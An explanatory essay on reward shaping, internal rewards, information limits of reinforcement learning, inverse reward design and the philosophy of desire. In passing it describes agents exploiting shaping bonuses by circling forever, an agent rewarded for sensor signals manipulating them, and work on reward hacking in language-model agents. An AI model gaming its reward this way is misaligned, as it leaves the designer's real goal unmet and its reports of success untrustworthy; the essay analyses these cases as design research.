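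Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer to a goal 1,000 metres away and loses nothing for moving away. Ignoring discounting, it would earn 1,000 points by riding straight there. If it rode in a circle with a radius of 50 metres, it would spend half its time approaching the goal and earn about 100 points per lap for as long as it kept riding. After eleven laps, it would have earned more than by riding straight to the goal. If the reward were instead the change in a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, the agent would lose those 100 points as it moved away again on each lap.

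The forager can have the same problem. If it gets a bonus of 3 each time it walks from the camp to the ridge, and loses nothing by returning, then going straight to the spring is worth 3 + 9 = 12, but walking back and forth forever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 15.8. Even a forager that knew the whole map would never reach the water, and more experience wouldn't change its behavior. The designer wanted to convey that the ridge is on the way to the spring, but instead made climbing the ridge a final goal, as eating is for Forager B.

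Other kinds of reward aren't always harmful. If the bonus were below about 2.1, the forager would still go straight to the spring. Ng and colleagues show only that any other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises every change that preserves the best policies in a given task. But to know that a bonus of 2 was safe, the designer would have to know how far away the spring was and how much the water was worth, whereas a potential is safe even if the designer is wrong about both.

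### Limited agents do better with different goals

However, the experiments with optimal reward functions showed that a designer should sometimes change the agent's goal. Sorg, Singh and Lewis studied how the benefit of doing so depends on the agent's limits in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). They call the designer's measure the objective reward and the agent's measure the internal reward.

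They conjecture, without proving it, that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from a different reward. This follows almost directly from their definitions. They represent an agent as a mapping from everything that has happened to what it does next, and the unlimited design space contains every such mapping. The designer can therefore already choose the mapping that scores best on the objective reward, and no internal reward can produce a better one.

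"Unlimited" is a strong condition here, because the best mapping for an environment already reflects the facts about that environment. An agent with unlimited computing power but little information would still count as limited. Rayo and Robson's animal, for example, reasons perfectly but doesn't know what past winters were like.

Sorg and colleagues tested how the advantage varies with planning depth, the number of steps an agent looks ahead. They used the bird in three corridors from the last section, but let it see the worm from anywhere. The bird needs at most 8 steps to reach and eat a worm. If it looks only 3 steps ahead and the worm is 6 steps away, every plan it considers earns an objective reward of zero, so it picks one at random.

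The internal reward again combined a reward for eating with one for actions the bird hadn't taken recently. This gave even short plans different values, so the bird explored systematically until the worm came within its planning range. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best combination at each planning depth from 0 to 9, then measured the results over 200 trials of 200,000 steps each.

At depth 0, the internal reward made no difference, because a bird that doesn't plan moves at random whatever its reward. It also made no difference at depths of 8 or more, because the objective reward already led to the best behaviour. At depths in between, it helped greatly, and in some cases a bird with the best internal reward did at least as well as one with the objective reward that planned two steps further ahead. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other kinds of limits, with the largest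 benefit somewhere between an agent too limited to use any reward and one that needs no help.

Other tests used birds that could plan any number of steps ahead but had faulty models of their world. In one test, the bird couldn't tell apart two squares in a dark room. In another, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, but its model left out any effect of the worm's position on the bird's movements. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

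| World | Random moves | Objective reward | Best internal reward | Best bird that goes the long way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

With the objective reward, the bird in the first of these worlds kept entering the dark room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best internal reward penalised the bird for being in places where its model had recently made errors, so it took the longer way round.

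The same penalty kept the other bird away from the fan. When Sorg and colleagues swapped the rewards found for the two worlds, the birds ate 89.6 worms per 1,000 steps in the dark-room world and 78.2 in the fan world, almost as many as before or slightly more. Both reward functions contain a fact about the learner, that its plans fail where its model is poor. This fact is useful in both worlds, and neither function refers to a room or a fan.

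In the last section's version of the corridors, the bird couldn't see the worm from a distance and had to keep exploring, so a potential could not have replaced the internal reward. Sorg and colleagues point out that research on shaping mostly aims to help agents settle on a good policy sooner, whereas some of their agents do best if they never settle. They mention another temporary reward, which Kolter and Ng studied in 2009 and which isn't potential-based. It is a bonus for rarely tried actions, and it shrinks each time the agent tries them.

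A permanent reward that suits a limited agent may not suit a more capable one. In the last experiment, a Q-learner had to swing a two-jointed pendulum until its tip rose above a line at a height of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. The objective reward was −1 per step. The best internal reward was about *h* − 0.1, where *h* is the height of the tip, and it helped at every resolution at which the agent could represent its situation except the coarsest. But crossing the line ends the task, so an agent skilful enough to hold the tip at 0.4, earning 0.3 per step, would have a reason never to cross it.

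Nobody observed that behaviour in the experiment, and the pendulum may not allow it. The planning experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because each depth had its own reward, so no bird kept an old reward after becoming a better planner. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a way to adjust the internal reward during the agent's life. In principle, this would let a designer weaken a reward as the agent came to need it less.

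### How much a reward can teach

A reward function may contain a great deal of information, but the agent learns it only through the rewards it receives. Suppose an agent makes an attempt at a task, called an episode, and learns only whether it passed or failed. If it expects to pass with probability *p*, the result gives it on average

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and less for any other value. When *p* is 0.01, it is about 0.08 bits, because the agent nearly always fails and expected to. After *N* episodes, there are only 2ᴺ possible records of passes and failures, so the results can distinguish between at most 2ᴺ possibilities.

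An agent often learns far less than this. If it has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000, and hears only whether each guess is right, its first guess gives it about 0.01 bits, and it will need about 500 guesses on average. Telling it the number would give it about 10 bits at once. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 training runs on a task of this kind, in which the difference appeared as predicted. The task was designed to isolate that difference, so the result doesn't show how large the gap is in ordinary training.

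Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman published with the AI company in 2025, applies the same reasoning to language models. Developers often train these models with policy gradients, a method that makes successful attempts more likely. Each update is the product of two terms, G = S × A. S is the change to the model that would make the attempt more likely, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt scored than average. The model's own attempt determines S before anyone scores it, so only A can carry news about the unknown reward function R. If A can take *B* different values, then

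I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ *B*

The left side is the information the update provides about R, given everything that happened before. If there are only two possible values, this information is at most 1 bit, however large the model is. A model that never passes learns nothing, because its advantage is always the same.

Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. The rewards provided at most 1 bit per attempt, or 320,000 bits in total. Training a small add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as changing all the model's weights. Thinking Machines also estimates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million episodes. At 1 bit each, that is about 660 kilobytes, roughly the size of a long novel in plain text.

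The small add-on's success is consistent with the bound but doesn't test it closely. Thinking Machines cite a finding that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the add-on could have held about 6 million bits, almost twenty times the supposed maximum. They also caution that the 1-bit-per-episode figure may apply only to policy gradients. An agent that learns to predict what it observes can learn much more from the same episode, as the rats did when they learned which lever came before the salt.

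In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with the way language models first learn, by predicting every word or word fragment in a large body of text. He estimates that a model gains 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from reinforcement learning than from this prediction.

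Yet reinforcement learning works well in practice. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that it can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or thousands of training steps, with clear gains after as few as ten. The essay, which is avowedly speculative, suggests that reinforcement learning provides few bits of information but they all concern the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task.

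As evidence, the essay points out that models improve less when they learn to imitate their own successful attempts, even though they then get feedback on every word. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the model wrote those attempts itself. The only new information it gets is which attempts passed, which is again at most 1 bit per attempt.

The essay accepts the bound and agrees that reinforcement learning succeeds only when the model can already nearly do the task. Ten training steps of the size used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero include 5,120 attempts, and so provide at most 5,120 bits. That would be far too few to teach a language, but 20 bits are enough to pick one strategy out of a million that the model can already carry out. An answer key can therefore contain far more facts than a model learns from being graded against it.

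More frequent rewards can convey more, since each one may contain something the agent didn't expect. Potential-based rewards are an extreme case. A forager that receives them at every step can learn from its first move that the ridge is promising. If it received only their discounted total at the end, it would get −4 whichever route it took, so it would learn nothing about the routes.

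## What an agent could learn by examining its own goals

A learner that only receives rewards learns very little from each attempt about the function that produces them. The self-knowledge claim is that an agent that could inspect the function itself might learn much more, possibly including facts that its designer had used but never passed on in any other form. The foragers, the animal that stored fat and the artificial learners all acted on their goals without drawing conclusions from them, so they don't show whether the claim could be true.

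### Facts that a goal takes for granted

A goal about diamonds only makes sense if the agent's model of the world includes diamonds. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes that an agent compute utility in two steps, first inferring a model of its environment from experience and then evaluating what the model contains. Because the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model, the function must include specifications, such as a description of a diamond, for the agent to match to structures in the model later. According to the paper, these specifications "constitute prior assumptions about the environment", so the approach will not work in every environment. If nothing in the model matches, the agent may fail, or it may keep learning to look for a match.

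An agent could learn something from such a specification before exploring. If its goal describes carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others, its designer presumably expected it to find some. But this is only evidence of what the designer believed, which could be wrong. An engineer in 1750 might have written a goal about phlogiston, a substance that many chemists then thought burning things gave off, and the agent would have had the same reason to expect to find it, though it doesn't exist. Evolved goals don't depend on a designer's beliefs. Natural selection rarely maintains a detector for something that made no difference to an animal's ancestors, so a rat that understood this could infer from its sodium receptor that its ancestors came across sodium.

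The assumptions behind a goal may also fail gradually, as the agent learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces its model, or ontology, with a better one in which its goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no reference to atoms, so it can't tell which states of that model it wants.

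A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors report, since the set of possible reports stays the same whatever the agent learns. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent rewarded for certain signals may try to manipulate the signals. A crisis also can't occur if every hypothesis the agent can consider uses the original terms. But that agent would have to express its new findings in those terms, and if the terms were inadequate, it would become more and more confused.

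### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the agent's old model, O₀, to its new one, O₁. The old utility function U gives a number to each state of O₀. If the agent can find a function φ that maps each state of O₁ to the corresponding state of O₀, it can evaluate a new state *s* as U(φ(*s*)). A new state may correspond to several old ones, so φ gives a probability to each, and the new state's utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

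To find φ, the method compares how the two models behave. In each model, a matrix T*ˣ* gives the probabilities of moving between states under action *x*, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The method also needs a function ψ from old states to new ones. If φ and ψ are good translations, the agent can predict an action's result in the new model by translating its state into the old model, predicting the result there, and translating back. So ψT₀*ˣ*φ should be close to T₁*ˣ*, and A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same should hold with the models swapped. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the φ and ψ with the smallest total.

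He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It wants to be at the right end, so its utilities are 0, 0, 0 and 1. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. A simple search, repeated ten times from random starting points, matched the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one. It matched the new second location to the old second, the new fourth to the old third, and the new middle location to each of those old locations with a probability of about a half. The translated utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still goes to the right end.

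The result is less obvious for other goals. If the agent had wanted to be as far right as possible, with utilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the same translation to the longer corridor would give about 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 1. The agent would still prefer locations further to the right, but a step at either end of the corridor would add twice as much utility as a step in the middle. It would therefore take gambles that an agent with evenly spaced utilities would refuse. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models.

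The method can translate the goal only because the agent still has its old model. The list 0, 0, 0, 1 contains nothing about a corridor, so an agent that kept the list but forgot the model could learn almost nothing from it except that there were once four states. The method also always produces an answer, because the probabilities that φ gives to the old states add up to 1 even when none of them is a good match. An agent that had wanted phlogiston would come to want whatever behaved most like it. A large remaining mismatch would at least indicate that the goal's assumptions had been wrong.

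### A craving as evidence

An agent that knows how it came to have a goal can learn more than the goal's terms reveal. Suppose somebody who craves sugar knows nothing about nutrition but understands natural selection. She initially gives a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that sugar helped her ancestors survive. She thinks that selection would have left her with a craving for it with probability 0.8 if it helped them and 0.1 if it did not. By Bayes' rule, noticing the craving raises her probability to

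(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

If she had noticed she had no craving, her probability would have fallen to 0.06 / 0.69, or about 0.09. Either way, she would have learned something about the past from her own desires. A forager can use the same correlation between goals and environments that lets a biologist identify the forager's valley.

An agent can make this inference only if it can examine its goals. People can notice that they like sugar, but the Q-learner in the hungry-thirsty world had only a table of estimated rewards, and its program could not examine the reward function that produced them. Even people have limited access, since it is hard to tell by introspection whether a liking is inborn or learned, and a taste acquired from advertising would not be evidence about a person's ancestors.

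It also requires a model of the designer, here the two probabilities 0.8 and 0.1. If selection often produced cravings for useless things, raising the second probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the craving would raise her probability only to 0.46. If both were 0.8, it would stay at 0.3. The strength of a craving is even harder to interpret, because Samuelson and Swinkels found that selection might leave animals with no craving for a valuable food if they could already judge its value well.

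The conclusion is also about the past. Suppose she thinks that a food that helped her ancestors has a 0.5 chance of being good for her now, and that a food that didn't help them has a 0.1 chance. Her craving then raises the probability that sugar is good for her from 0.22 to 0.41, so she should still think it probably isn't. If she later reads reliable research on both her ancestors' diet and modern health, she will learn nothing more about sugar from the craving.

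### Counting the same fact twice

An agent that infers a fact from its goal still has the goal. If the designer chose the goal to make up for the agent's ignorance of that fact, the fact now influences the agent's decisions twice, through the goal and through the agent's new belief. The arithmetic that follows extends Rayo and Robson's model to show the size of this error, though they don't consider this case themselves.

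In the winter fat example, Nature's signal was *s* = 10, the animal's was *t* = 4, and Nature's share of the precision, λ, was 0.75. The taste term, −3(*x* − 10)², led the animal to store 8.5 units, the best amount given both signals.

Now suppose the animal can examine its utility function. It finds that the taste centres on 10 and correctly infers that Nature's signal was 10. It can also work out how far to trust that signal. If it knows that its own signal has a variance of 3, and that selection set the coefficient at 3 to suit an ignorant animal, it can conclude that Nature's signal has a variance of 1. It combines the signals by Bayes' rule and correctly expects the winter to require 8.5 units. But it still has the taste, so apart from a constant it maximises −(*x* − 8.5)² − 3(*x* − 10)², and stores

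(8.5 + 3 × 10) / 4 = 9.625

units. Its expected loss of fitness, given both signals, rises from 0.75 to about 2.02, so it does worse after learning a true and relevant fact and reasoning correctly about it.

The animal that counts the fact twice gives Nature's signal a weight of 1 − (1 − λ)² when the correct weight is λ. If λ = 0.75, the weight it uses is 0.9375, so it acts as if Nature's signal were 15 times as precise as its own, when it is only 3 times as precise. The rescaled forager can make the same mistake. If it inferred from its utilities that the odds of nourishment were nine to one, it would act as though they were 81 to one. If a bitter smell left the informed forager indifferent, the rescaled forager would still act as though the odds were nine to one in favour of the meal.

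The animal has no reason of its own to correct the error, which is an error only by the designer's measure. Because the animal wants, among other things, to be close to 10 units, storing 9.625 units gives it an expected utility of about −2.4, compared with −7.5 for storing 8.5. If it wanted only offspring and treated its other inclinations as advice about how to have them, the taste for 10 units would no longer be a final goal, and the animal would use it as evidence but give it no further weight.

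A designer that expected the animal to make this inference could weaken the taste, because the animal would no longer be ignorant of *s*. But the coefficient shouldn't fall to zero, or the animal would have nothing to infer *s* from. With a coefficient of 0.01, an animal that could read its utility function exactly would still find the number 10 and would store about 8.51 units. It would need another way to learn how reliable the number was, since the coefficient would no longer indicate that.

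### Inferring what the designer meant

Engineers can make the same kind of inference useful by building an agent that doesn't take its reward function literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. Singh and colleagues had studied limited agents whose designer could choose their rewards well, whereas this paper considers a designer who is limited. She writes a reward that works in the environments where she tests the robot, but overlooks what might happen elsewhere.

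The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let *w* be the weights the designer really wants, *w*′ the weights she wrote down, and *M* the training environment she had in mind. A robot that pursues *w*′ in *M* will follow paths with certain average features, which can be written φ(*w*′). The model assumes that the designer is likelier to write a reward function the better the resulting behaviour is by her real standards:

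P(*w*′ | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp[β × *w* · φ(*w*′)]

Here *w* · φ(*w*′) is the value of that behaviour to the designer, and β represents how good she is at designing rewards. If β is zero, she picks at random. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer what she wants:

P(*w* | *w*′, *M*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp[β × *w* · φ(*w*′)] / Z(*w*)

Z(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function she could have written. It accounts for values of *w* that would make all behaviour look good.

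Suppose a robot in the training environment can reach its target by a short route over grass or a longer one over dirt. If the designer dislikes driving on grass, the dirt route is worth 2 to her and the grass route 0. If she doesn't mind it, the dirt route is worth 1 and the grass route 2. She can write a reward function that sends the robot over dirt or one that sends it over grass, and she chooses the dirt one. With β = 1, she would make that choice with probability 0.88 if she disliked driving on grass and 0.27 if she didn't mind it. A robot that started with even odds should therefore assign a probability of 0.77 to her disliking it. With β = 5, that probability would be over 0.99.

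The robot learns nothing about lava from this. Neither route contains lava, so the designer's view of it doesn't affect the value of either one. Even if her reward function gives lava a weight of zero, the robot shouldn't conclude that she thinks lava is harmless.

To act on this uncertainty, the robot has to avoid risk. If it maximised its expected reward, it would behave as though it were certain of the average weights. A robot that thought lava equally likely to be good or bad would then treat it as neutral and might drive across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample possible weights from the robot's probabilities and have it choose the path that does best under the worst weights in the sample. In a preliminary comparison, picking the worst weights separately for each step was much more reliable than picking them once for the whole path. The robot also needs a standard for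 what counts as bad, and the average features of its behaviour in training worked best.

### Robots that had never seen lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were similar but also contained 5% lava, and the researchers measured how often a robot drove onto the lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. In a second version, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that followed the written reward literally might head for the lava. One that used inverse reward design took into account that its designer could equally well have put the same weights on the other sensor, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

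Two harder versions had no indicator for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each square that varied with the terrain, and the researchers built the written reward from 1,000 examples each of dirt, grass and target. One version fitted the reward directly to the 50 numbers. The other first trained a classifier to give each square one of those three labels and based the reward on that label, so the classifier had to label lava as dirt, grass or target.

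Robots that used inverse reward design drove onto lava less often than robots that took their reward function literally, whether or not they had an indicator for lava. The version with the classifier was much harder for all the robots. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target, which attracted the literal robots. The robots using inverse reward design had to reason from the classifier's labels, which left out some of the information that made lava look unfamiliar.

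The experiments show that a robot can use its reward function to identify what the designer failed to consider, but they didn't test the method on rewards written by real designers. The researchers picked the rewards at random in the two simpler versions and fixed them in advance in the others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method also requires the robot to solve a planning problem for many possible rewards. It can't find the designer's real preferences if no weighting of the available features expresses them.

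### What later research has added

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that a robot could use its remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) develops this idea by combining their method with active learning, in which a learner requests the information it needs. It keeps the original preference for actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights. Research on language models still cites the original method, as in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which returns to an older set of grid worlds for testing AI safety.

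Other results suggest limits on what such a robot could infer. The formula depends on an assumption about the designer's competence, which the robot can't read from the reward. Mindermann and Armstrong examine a similar difficulty with inferring preferences from behaviour in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. If nobody knows how rational an agent is, its behaviour isn't enough to determine what it wants, and as the title indicates, favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. A robot that was wrong about how its designer makes mistakes could become confident that she wanted something she didn't.

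Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a reward function derived from a *k*-bit message can contain at most *k* bits of information about what the designer wants. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes would need impractically many bits to be safe. Inverse reward design can't extract more information than the designer supplied, but it can help an agent notice which questions the designer's message left open.

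Their model also rules out the kind of inference that the person with the craving made. It assumes that, given the designer's real preferences, the agent's reward function is independent of the environment, so an agent that knew what its designer wanted could learn nothing about the world from its reward function. This assumption is reasonable for an engineer who has never seen where her robot will work. It doesn't fit the hungry-thirsty world, where the penalty for thirst existed only because thirst prevented the agents from eating. An agent that knew its designer cared only about meals could have inferred that connection from the penalty.

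The person with the craving knows what selection favours and infers what the world was like, while the robot in Lavaland knows what the training world was like and infers what its designer wants. An agent that knows neither faces the same ambiguity as an observer who tries to separate beliefs from utilities. If a robot finds in its reward function a large penalty for driving on grass, its designer may care about the lawn, or she may care only about the robot and believe that grass is slippery. The penalty is the same in both cases, but the robot would act differently on artificial grass depending on which explanation it accepted.

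## Whether a desire can be true or false

Philosophers disagree about whether desires can themselves be true or false, or can only be evidence for true or false conclusions. For example, a robot that finds a penalty for driving on grass in its reward function can draw a true or false conclusion from it. The penalty itself may be neither true nor false, just as a layer of rock is neither, even though a geologist can be wrong about what it shows.

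### Direction of fit

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man's list doesn't match what he buys, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if the detective's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. When a belief doesn't match the world, the belief needs correcting, but a desire that doesn't match the world is satisfied by changing the world.

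In *Reason and Desire*, the philosopher Michael Smith (1988) uses this distinction to argue that no belief can be a motive, because having a motive means having a goal, and goals have the second direction of fit. *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith 1987) distinguishes the two states by what they tend to do. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when its holder perceives that *p* is false, while a desire that *p* tends to persist and dispose its holder to bring *p* about. The theory is named after David Hume, who held that no belief rationally requires a desire and no desire rationally requires a belief.

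Forager B's taste for food counts as a desire by this test. It makes B eat when B isn't eating, and it persisted when B learned that the food was harmful. On the Humean view, the taste is a desire that B eat, and its content doesn't include nourishment, so what B learned didn't contradict it. Even if the taste occurred only in valleys where the food is nourishing, it could still contain no knowledge of those valleys.

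Humeans allow that a desire can be mistaken in a derived sense, when it rests on a false belief. Michael Smith discusses a man who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it contains gin and tonic, when it contains gin and petrol. For Hume, the false belief is the only thing wrong with this desire. If Forager C wanted a harmful food because it believed the food was nourishing, its desire would be mistaken in the same way. Forager B's desire would not be mistaken in this way, because no belief produced it.

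### Information without a statement

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) explains how something can carry information without stating anything. On his definition, a signal carries the information that P if the probability of P is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age in this sense, and a desire could likewise carry information about an environment.

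This standard is stricter than correlation. The taste that made the biologist 90% sure that a forager came from a nourishing valley didn't carry that information by Dretske's definition. A taste that occurred in every nourishing valley and nowhere else would carry it, even if too weak to make a forager eat.

Information of this kind can't be false. If foragers sometimes have a taste where the food is useless, the taste doesn't carry the information that the food is nourishing. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske explained error in terms of functions. A fuel gauge stuck at full misrepresents the tank because its function is to indicate how much fuel is left. A tree that failed to grow a ring one year doesn't misrepresent its age, because the function of rings isn't to indicate age. Whether B's taste can be false depends on whether its function is to indicate nourishment or only to make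 B eat. Selection preserved the taste because of what it made foragers do, which suggests that its function is only to make B eat, although the taste did foragers good only because the food was nourishing.

### Signals that describe and direct

Ruth Millikan argues in "Pushmi-Pullyu Representations" (1995) that in simple animals, a single representation can both describe the world and direct behavior. A honeybee's dance varies with the location of nectar, and other bees respond by flying there, so the dance both describes where the nectar is and directs the bees to it. The bees don't need a separate belief and desire to respond.

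On Millikan's account, a signal describes the condition that must hold for the response to succeed in the way that led selection to preserve the signal. A bee's dance is false if the nectar has gone. A sweet taste might similarly describe a food as a source of energy and direct the animal to swallow it. If so, the taste of saccharin is a false signal. Her account also suggests why it is hard to say whether a mayfly that lays its eggs on asphalt has a false belief or a misdirected desire. It may have a single state that falsely describes the road as water and directs the mayfly to lay, with no separate belief or desire.

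In these cases, a signal is false on a particular occasion. B's taste term is a standing rule that gives value to every meal. That rule might be neither true nor false, even if each signal it produced were one or the other.

Some animals also store descriptions separately from directions. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever as soon as they needed sodium, so they must have stored what the lever led to separately from any direction to avoid it. Millikan accepts that more sophisticated animals have separate beliefs and desires, which they must combine to decide what to do.

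### Why a simple animal would have preferences

In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) asks why evolution would give animals preferences at all. He defines preferences as states that represent the expected value of the actions available to an animal. They needn't be conscious or figure in reasoning, so he thinks some insects plausibly have them.

Animals can make some choices without preferences. Sea slugs eat almost anything, and would eat the eggs they had just laid if a hormone released during egg-laying didn't suppress feeding. The slug acts as if it knew that eating its eggs would harm its reproduction, but it doesn't represent them as having a low value, and it has no preference about them that could be true or false.

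Spurrett argues that preferences exist because they make choices more efficient. If an animal sees a predator near a watering hole, whether it should drink depends on how thirsty it is, how great the danger is and what else it could be doing. Its needs change, its actions can help or harm it in many ways, and it can't use the same muscles for two things at once. An animal that can compare the values of its options tends to choose better than one with a fixed order of priorities. An animal that always put eating first, for example, would give up any amount of water for a crumb of food.

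Kim Sterelny argues that a fixed order is often good enough, because the parts of a body share interests and so send one another reliable signals about its needs. Spurrett replies that needs can be hard to track even when no signal is deceptive. Salt receptors, for instance, respond differently depending on how much sodium is already in the body, so their signals are ambiguous. He also cites recordings from neurons that control eye movements, whose activity before a choice varied with the expected return from each movement. These recordings came from monkeys, so they show that some brains represent relative value, but they don't show that simple brains do. Spurrett claims only that preferences are one workable solution, and accepts that an animal has to use resources to produce and process them.

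A preference can be wrong about how valuable something is, as when an animal values a drink of saccharin far more highly than its contribution to survival or reproduction warrants. But a value is a single number that combines many facts. It could be too high because the drink contains no energy or because a predator is waiting beside it. So even a preference that misrepresents the value of drinking doesn't contain the specific falsehood that the drink provides energy.

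### Desires as appearances and as beliefs

Dennis Stampe ("The Authority of Desire", 1987) and Graham Oddie (*Value, Reality, and Desire*, 2005) hold that to desire something is for it to seem good. On this view, someone can desire a thing they know is bad because it still seems good to them, just as a stick half in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. This plausibly describes B after the evidence, when it believed the food was harmful and still wanted it.

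In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory defends the bolder view that to desire to do something just is to believe that one has a reason to do it. He thinks a single state can have both directions of fit, as long as they apply to different propositions. Someone who wants to eat represents it as true that he has a reason to eat, and is disposed to make it true that he eats. On this view, a desire to do something is false if one has no reason to do it.

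Gregory objects to the appearance view with an example. A trailer made a remake of *Conan the Barbarian* look thrilling, but he had heard from reviews and friends that it was terrible, so he didn't much want to see it. He argues that their testimony changed what he wanted but not how the film appeared to him.

The example is more convincing for a considered desire than for an innate taste, which may persist whatever other people say. Gregory distinguishes hunger from the desire to eat, since someone on a religious fast can be hungry without wanting food. He also suggests that simpler animals may have drives instead of desires. If so, many of the inherited tastes that evolutionary models describe are not desires in his sense, and his theory doesn't imply that they can be false.

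Both views also need a standard of what is good or what counts as a reason. Eating the food is bad for B's survival but is the best choice by B's utility function, so whether the food falsely seems good to B depends on which standard applies. In *The Guise of the Good* (1992), Velleman questions whether people have to see what they want as good. If Satan wants things because they are bad, his desires don't present them as good. Gregory would reply that Satan still believes he has reasons to do bad things.

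### Lewis's argument

If a desire were a belief about goodness, it could be true or false like any other belief. David Lewis argued in "Desire as Belief" (1988) and a sequel (1996) that a simple version of this idea conflicts with standard decision theory. For any proposition A, let A° be the proposition that A would be good. The version he tested is

V(A) = C(A°)

where C is the agent's probability and V is desirability in Jeffrey's sense, a weighted average over the ways A could come true, on a scale from 0 to 1.

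Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 0.5 chance of rain tonight and, independently, a 0.6 chance that rain would be good for her crops. For simplicity, rain has a value of 1 if it is good and 0 if it is not. A neighbour who knows the forecast and the state of her fields then tells her only that it will rain, rain would be good, or both. She can now rule out the case where it stays dry and rain would not be good, and she uses Bayes' rule to raise the probabilities of the other three cases by the same factor.

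| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, which is good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Rain, which is not good | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| No rain, though it would be good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| No rain, and it would not be good | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Belief that rain would be good** | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| **Desire for rain** | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6 |

Her belief that rain would be good and her desire for rain start out equal, but the belief depends on all the possibilities, while the desire depends only on those in which it rains. When the neighbour ruled out a possibility in which it stays dry, only the belief changed.

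Lewis argues more generally that learning that A is true shouldn't change how desirable A is, because V(A) already assumes that A is true. If desire always equals belief in goodness, learning A can't change the belief in A° either, so A and A° must be independent. They may be independent at first, but ordinary evidence can make them dependent, as it did for the farmer.

*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) explains that the 1988 proof uses evidence that shifts probabilities without making anything certain. The belief then changes as a linear function of the shift, while the desire changes as a ratio of two linear functions. Requiring the two to be only nearly equal or proportional doesn't help, because they can move far apart in either direction. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* proves a stronger version of the result but suggests that it might apply only to extremely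 idealised agents.

### Replies to Lewis

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replaced Lewis's equation with V(A) = C(A°|A), so that the strength of a desire for A equals the degree of belief that A is good, given that A is true. The farmer's conditional belief is 0.6 both before and after her neighbour speaks, so it still matches her desire.

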